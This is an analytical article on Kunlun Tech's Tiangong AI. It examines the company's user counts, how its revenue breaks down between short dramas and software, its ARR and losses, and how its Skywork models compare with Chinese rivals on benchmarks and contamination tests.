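According to Kunlun figures also reported by Securities Times, the agent's heaviest users averaged more than 40 exchanges on a single project, and the agent's revenue tripled within a month of the release of 3.0. Kunlun did not say how many heavy users there were or what the revenue was before it tripled.

### How many people use Tiangong?

Tiangong probably has few users by the standards of the Chinese market. The top tier in May 2026 consisted of ByteDance's Doubao, with 382 million monthly active users, Alibaba's Qwen, with 167 million, and DeepSeek, with 130 million, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile reported by TechNode (2026).

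Kunlun's annual summary reports 284 million monthly users for the Opera browser and 34 million for Opera's gaming version, but gives no user count for the Tiangong assistant, the search engine or the agent. Kunlun would probably have published Tiangong's numbers too if they were large.

Kunlun's low sales in China also make it unlikely that Tiangong is a popular paid product there. In the first half of 2026 Kunlun had revenue of 5.359 billion yuan, of which 5.203 billion came from abroad, according to Yicai's *昆仑万维2026上半年营收同比增长43.55%至53.59亿，全栈AI战略进入商业兑现期* (2026). The remaining 156 million yuan, or about $22 million, covers everything Kunlun sold in China, so Chinese customers cannot have paid it more than that for Tiangong in those six months. The growth rates in the same article imply domestic revenue of about 292 million yuan a year earlier, so it fell by nearly half. Games or other old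 businesses may account for the fall, and a free assistant can have many users without earning anything.

DoNews reported that an internal Kunlun letter in February 2026 required all employees to program with OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and that those who fell short risked dismissal. Kunlun may not have had a comparable tool to offer them, since it did not release SkyClaw, its language model for agents, until three months later. Still, it evidently did not consider Tiangong good enough for its own programmers in early 2026.

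### What "Tiangong AI" revenue contains

Kunlun's strongest figure is the revenue of its Tiangong AI segment, which Huxiu's *昆仑万维AI业务ARR突破8亿美元 市场迎来估值重估时刻* (2026) puts at 2.369 billion yuan in 2025, up 252 percent. The segment is much broader than the language model or the assistant. The "Tiangong AI" section of the annual summary describes short-drama platforms, music, games, the agent, Linky and a project to develop AI chips.

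Short dramas are series made of very short episodes for phones. Kunlun runs two platforms for them outside China: DramaWave, where viewers pay, and FreeReels, which is free. They earned 1.617 billion yuan in 2025, up 865 percent, according to DoNews. Working back from the growth rates gives approximate figures for 2024:

| Revenue, million yuan | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short dramas | 168 | 1,617 | 865% |
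| Rest of the Tiangong AI segment | 506 | 752 | 49% |
| Whole segment | 674 | 2,369 | 252% |

Dramas accounted for 68 percent of the segment's revenue and about 85 percent of its growth. The other products together grew by about half, compared with 252 percent for the segment as a whole. CFi.CN's *昆仑万维AI全栈布局爆发 ARR已突破8亿美元* (2026) puts revenue from "AI software technology" at 200 million yuan, or 2.4 percent of the company's total.

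It is also unclear how much of the 2025 drama revenue counts as AI revenue. In its annual summary, Kunlun still described a catalogue of dramas with human actors alongside AI-generated ones, and it reported that the AI share of new releases rose rapidly in the first quarter of 2026. By July 2026, AI generated more than 90 percent of DramaWave's new releases. Even then, Kunlun's production system used two rivals' video models, ByteDance's Seedance and Kuaishou's Kling, as well as its own SkyReels.

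银杏科技 (2026) argued in *昆仑万维用AI“以旧换新”* that Kunlun is shedding unfashionable old businesses to look more like a pure AI company. DoNews reported that Kunlun agreed to sell a card-and-board-games subsidiary for 750 million yuan, which fits that description. But the drama business is real. Its platforms took in about $10 million in March 2025, nearly $36 million a month at the end of that year and more than $65 million in June 2026.

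### The $800 million figure

On 2 July 2026 Kunlun announced that its AI business had passed $800 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR). More than $700 million of that came from dramas and more than $100 million from AI tools, according to Yicai's *昆仑万维：天工AI业务ARR突破8亿美元* (2026).

ARR is an estimate of the next twelve months' income, and software companies usually base it on subscriptions and contracts. Kunlun appears to multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve. At the end of 2025, $36 million a month came to $432 million a year, and Kunlun reported "over $400 million". The calculation assumes that viewers will keep spending at the same rate, although they can stop whenever they lose interest in the dramas. Huxiu accepted the use of ARR but argued that investors should value Kunlun's at a discount for this reason.

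The $100 million for AI tools is better evidence of demand for Kunlun's software. Revenue from AI software technology was about $28 million in 2025, so sales more than tripled if "AI tools" and "AI software technology" cover the same products. Kunlun has not said how much of the $100 million comes from the agent or from access to its language models.

### Revenue and losses

Kunlun's total revenue rose 45 percent in 2025, to 8.198 billion yuan, but the company lost 1.593 billion yuan, almost exactly as much as in 2024. In 2023 it had made a profit of 1.258 billion yuan. Without one-off items, the 2025 loss was 1.725 billion yuan. The company's operations used 736 million yuan in cash, after bringing in 290 million the year before.

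In 2025, Kunlun spent 4.182 billion yuan on sales and marketing, or 51 percent of its revenue, compared with 1.676 billion on research and development. Sales and marketing spending rose by about 1.88 billion yuan, while revenue from the whole Tiangong AI segment rose by about 1.70 billion. Some of that spending was for Opera and other businesses, but Kunlun attributed the increase to winning users for its dramas, music, agent and social app.

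Kunlun returned to profit in the first half of 2026, earning 1.088 billion yuan, which it credited to a recovery in its investments. Excluding one-off items, it lost 457 million yuan, according to Yicai's *昆仑万维：上半年净利润10.88亿元 同比扭亏为盈* (2026).

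## How Tiangong compared with other Chinese models

Critics of Kunlun, including 银杏科技 in August 2026, say that its base model can't compete with those of its Chinese rivals, so the company acts as a middleman. According to 银杏科技, Kunlun pays for other companies' models, uses them to produce content cheaply, buys advertising to attract an audience, and keeps the remaining revenue. Through its ApiFree service, it buys access to GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in bulk and resells it at a markup. ByteDance released the video model Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026, and Kunlun added it to its drama-making tool within days. The Tiangong app had 3.06 million monthly users in June, compared with about 130 million for DeepSeek.

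The point about advertising is better supported than the point about models. 银杏科技 also reported a gross margin of 79 percent on Kunlun's AI dramas, so the dramas' direct costs, which should include fees for rivals' models, are only about a fifth of their revenue. Marketing is a far larger expense, at half of the whole company's revenue in 2025. Big cloud companies with good models also resell rivals' models, so doing this doesn't prove that Kunlun's own model is weak. Kunlun's published models, which outsiders can test, and rankings that Kunlun does not run provide better evidence.

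### Skywork-13B

Kunlun published Skywork-13B, a Chinese-English base model with 13 billion parameters, in October 2023. *Skywork* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model was trained on 3.2 trillion tokens, about half of them English, 40 percent Chinese and 8 percent code. Baichuan2-13B, from the Chinese start-up Baichuan, was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, and InternLM-20B, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was trained on 2.3 trillion.

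The team trained Skywork-13B on 512 Nvidia A800 chips for 39 days. Each chip processed 1,873 tokens a second, which comes to 3.2 trillion tokens in total, so the training figures are consistent with one another. The team also trained the model from scratch, rather than starting with another company's parameters. This is good evidence that Kunlun could build its own base model, at least a small one.

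Kunlun was also unusually open about the model. It released checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training, so that researchers could see how the model's abilities developed. It also published more than 150 billion of the more than 6 trillion tokens in SkyPile, the collection of mostly web text on which it trained the model. As far as the team knew, the published part was the largest open set of Chinese text for training language models.

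### Predicting Chinese text

Kunlun's main claim for Skywork-13B was that it modelled Chinese better than other open models of similar size. The team measured this by perplexity, which shows how much a real text surprises a model. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

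perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

The team collected Chinese articles and posts from six kinds of websites, all published after 1 September 2023. Skywork-13B's training data ended that June, and most of the other models came out before September, so few of them could have been trained on the texts. Skywork-13B had the lowest average perplexity. It came first in technology, films, government, finance and general news, and third in video games. Its lead was narrow, with Skywork-13B on average giving the right token about 1.03 times the probability that Alibaba's Qwen-14B did.

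Qwen-14B was clearly ahead of Skywork-13B on exams. Skywork-13B came first on three of four tests in Kunlun's own table of exam scores, but the table left out Qwen-14B, which Kunlun had included in its perplexity table. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) had reported Qwen-14B's scores the month before.

| Model | Perplexity, Chinese text | C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | MMLU (exams in English) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
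|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-13B | 9.42 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 9.67 | 72.1 | 66.3 | 61.3 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 9.81 | 58.1 | 59.2 | 52.8 |
| InternLM-20B | 10.34 | 58.8 | 62.0 | 52.6 |

The Qwen and Kunlun teams ran their tests separately, so differences of a point or less mean little. For example, the Qwen Technical Report gives Baichuan2-13B a score of 59.0 on C-Eval, while Kunlun gives it 58.1. But Qwen-14B's 11.5-point lead over Skywork-13B on C-Eval is far too large to be explained by separate testing.

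### Had the rivals seen the exam questions?

A model can get a misleadingly high exam score if its developer trained it on the questions. Wei, Zhao and colleagues devised a test for this using GSM8K, which has one set of questions for training and another for testing. For reference, they had GPT-4 write a third set of new questions in the same style, then measured each model's loss on all three sets. The loss, L, is the logarithm of the perplexity, so a low loss means the model predicts the questions and answers well.

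A model that has seen none of the three sets should find them about equally predictable. The team calculated two differences:

Δ₁ = L(test) − L(reference)

Δ₂ = L(test) − L(training)

A clearly negative Δ₁ suggests that the test questions leaked into the model's training data. A large positive Δ₂ suggests that the developer trained the model on GSM8K's training questions or something very similar.

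Qwen-14B's losses were 1.03 on the test questions, 1.14 on the reference questions and 0.42 on the training questions, which gives Δ₁ = 1.03 − 1.14 = −0.11 and Δ₂ = 1.03 − 0.42 = 0.61. Its perplexity was 2.8 on the test questions but only 1.5 on the training questions, so its training data very probably included the training questions or close copies of them.

| Model | L(test) | L(training) | L(reference) | Δ₁ | Δ₂ |
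|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-13B | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| InternLM-20B | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 1.09 | 0.72 | 1.12 | −0.03 | 0.37 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.78 | 0.39 | 1.29 | −0.51 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-14B | 1.03 | 0.42 | 1.14 | −0.11 | 0.61 |

The team concluded that the developers of Qwen, Baichuan2-13B, ChatGLM3-6B and Aquila2-34B may have trained heavily on the GSM8K training set or similar data. Only Aquila2-34B, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also had a strongly negative Δ₁, the sign that test data had leaked into training. Qwen's developers, Bai and colleagues, wrote that they had removed any instruction data that shared a run of 13 tokens with the test sets they used.

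GSM8K's makers published its training questions for models to train on, so using them that way is legitimate. But it makes comparisons with models that weren't trained on them unfair, and it may explain some of Qwen-14B's 5.5-point lead on GSM8K. The team tried the method only on GSM8K, so the results provide no evidence about the larger lead on C-Eval.

The method also misses some kinds of test preparation. If a developer trains a model on thousands of imitations of GSM8K, the losses on all three sets fall together, and both differences stay near zero. This may have happened with Skywork-13B. Its three losses were all about 1.0, while those of Llama 2 and the first Baichuan-13B were about 1.4. In the last stage of training, Kunlun used about 130 billion tokens, a fifth of them from exercises with solutions. The paper describes much of this material as closely related to C-Eval, MMLU and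 GSM8K.

Kunlun's team reported how much such practice helps. They trained an early copy of Skywork-13B on just 1 billion tokens of exercises. Its C-Eval score rose from 28.3 to 50.8 and its GSM8K score from 6.9 to 40.7, but it got worse at predicting ordinary English and Chinese text. Kunlun's exam scores therefore also partly reflect practice, even if the company avoided GSM8K's own questions.

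### Skywork-MoE

Kunlun made Skywork-MoE, published in June 2024, by upcycling Skywork-13B. Wei and colleagues tested when upcycling is worth doing by comparing mixture-of-experts models upcycled from a small model with 0.3 billion parameters against one trained from scratch. The model trained from scratch had caught up with the best upcycled one after 100 billion tokens of training and was ahead after 300 billion. The team attributed its lead to the difficulty of making experts different when they start out identical.

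The Skywork-MoE paper's rule of thumb is to upcycle an existing model if the budget for the new one is much smaller than the existing model's cost, and to train from scratch if the budget is at least twice that cost. By this rule, upcycling suited Kunlun only if it planned to spend less than twice as much on Skywork-MoE as it had on Skywork-13B.

Skywork-MoE's scores were close to those of the best Chinese open models of the time, though usually a little lower:

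| | Skywork-MoE | DeepSeek-67B | DeepSeek-V2 | Qwen1.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 146 billion | 67 billion | 236 billion | 72 billion |
| Active parameters | 22 billion | 67 billion | 21 billion | 72 billion |
| C-Eval | 82.2 | 66.1 | 81.7 | 84.1 |
| CMMLU (exams in Chinese) | 79.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| MMLU | 77.4 | 71.3 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.1 | 63.4 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
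| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.9 | 18.7 | 43.6 | 34.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 43.9 | 42.7 | 48.8 | 41.5 |

Kunlun's Skywork-MoE beat DeepSeek's older model on every test. It nearly matched Qwen1.5-72B while using less than a third as many parameters for each token, which should make it cheaper to run on a large scale. DeepSeek-V2 had slightly fewer active parameters than Skywork-MoE but scored higher on five of the six tests, leading by almost 12 points in competition mathematics. Wei and colleagues themselves concluded that Skywork-MoE trailed DeepSeek-V2.

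Kunlun made these measurements itself, but the model's weights are public, so anyone can test it, and the result isn't especially flattering. So in mid-2024 Kunlun had a respectable base model that was slightly behind the leaders. The sceptics' description fits the following year better.

### Reasoning models built on rivals' base models

In March 2025 Kunlun released Skywork R1V, a model that reasons about pictures. Its language model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B (Peng, Wang and colleagues, *Skywork R1V*, 2025). DeepSeek had made this model by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on worked solutions from its own reasoning model, R1.

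Kunlun connected this model to a vision encoder, a program that turns pictures into numbers, through a small adapter. The team first trained the adapter with an ordinary Qwen model on about 2 million examples, then replaced that model with DeepSeek's and adjusted the adapter again. Training changed only the adapter, not the vision encoder or either language model. The approach was efficient because it didn't require a huge collection of worked solutions to picture problems.

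R1V scored 69.0 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, compared with 63.9 for InternVL2.5-38B, an open model of the same size. On MathVista, which tests mathematics with pictures, R1V scored 67.5, below InternVL2.5-38B's 71.9. Kunlun also reported 94.0 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems in text. That score reflects almost none of Kunlun's own work, because text-only questions bypass the adapter and go to DeepSeek's unchanged model.

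Kunlun contributed more to Skywork-OR1, a family of reasoning models for mathematics and programming. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes building the family on the same series of DeepSeek models. Skywork's Hugging Face page for a preview version names DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the base model, and the European Open Source AI Index, which assesses the openness of AI models, lists the same base model for the final version.

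This time the team did retrain the language model. It attempted each problem many times, and an automatic checker gave each attempt a reward, r, of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training then used each attempt's advantage over the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If a quarter of the attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely, and success on a hard problem counts for more than success on an easy one. The team also found that a model tends to end up worse if it settles too early on one way of answering, so they adjusted the training to keep its attempts varied.

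The 32-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 57.8 to 72.8 on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It scored 82.2 and 73.3 on the two AIME tests, beating DeepSeek-R1 on both. Kunlun published the weights, training code and data, so other researchers can check the improvement.

Kunlun deserves credit for those 15 points, but the model that scored 57.8 before that training came from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Kunlun's researchers may have chosen it for convenience, since it could already write long chains of reasoning and other laboratories were experimenting with the same series. But a company with a leading base model would have had good reason to demonstrate these methods on it. Kunlun had also used one of Meta's models as the starting point for the open reasoning model it published in late 2024. The published reasoning models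 therefore can't support the claim that Kunlun has a competitive base model of its own, though they don't show what its closed Tiangong models run on.

### Independent rankings

SuperCLUE, a regularly updated ranking of language models on Chinese-language tests, began in May 2023, a few weeks after the first Tiangong test. Its founding paper, *SuperCLUE* (2023), called real users' ratings the most authoritative measure of a model. Such a ranking is harder to prepare for than a fixed exam like C-Eval, though its makers still decide which models to include and how to weight the questions.

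SuperCLUE's April 2024 edition tested 32 Chinese and foreign models on 2,194 questions. ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* (2024) explains that four AI models, including GPT-4 Turbo, graded the answers from 1 to 5. The SuperCLUE team checked the grading of 100 questions by hand and found an average reliability of 93.8 percent.

GPT-4 Turbo led the best Chinese models, from Baidu and Baichuan, by more than four points. Based on a year of top-three places, ChinAI identified a first tier of Chinese developers: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Baichuan, Moonshot and MiniMax. Kunlun was not on the list, so it had not established itself among the leaders after a year. Tiangong did not necessarily score poorly, since it could have ranked fourth every time or missed some editions.

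Other companies' models also led a 2025 test by the University of Hong Kong's business school, which compared the reasoning of 36 models in Chinese. According to HKU's *AI Reasoning and on Chinese Tasks Takes Centre Stage* (2025), ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro came first overall, just ahead of GPT-5, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 also did well.

银杏科技 reported that Tiangong was outside the top ten in SuperCLUE's August 2026 ranking, but did not give its exact place. This is the most direct independent evidence on the current base model, and it supports the sceptics. SkyClaw, the agent model that Kunlun released in May 2026, could be stronger at agent tasks, but there don't appear to be any independent results for it yet.

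### Kunlun's reply

Kunlun points to its music, video and world models as its real strengths, and it has some outside support. 银杏科技, despite criticizing the text model, reported that the Mureka music platform and the SkyReels V4 video model had each come first in international evaluations. With leading models in two fields, Kunlun is more than a reseller, even if it also buys Seedance for its dramas. But this success doesn't answer the criticism of the Tiangong language model, which Kunlun launched in 2023 as a match for ChatGPT.

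At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, chief executive Fang Han declared 2026 the first year of the world model. He predicted that such models would become basic infrastructure for the games industry within three to five years. 银杏科技 interpreted this focus on world models as a way to avoid competing directly with the largest companies in language models by working in a newer field that no company dominates yet.

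Kunlun presented Matrix-Game 3.5 at the same event. The model has 5 billion parameters, keeps about a minute of play in memory and generates 20 frames a second at 720p on a single graphics card. 银杏科技 judged it well behind Google's Genie 3 in performance, but thought it had the advantage of being easy for other developers to run.
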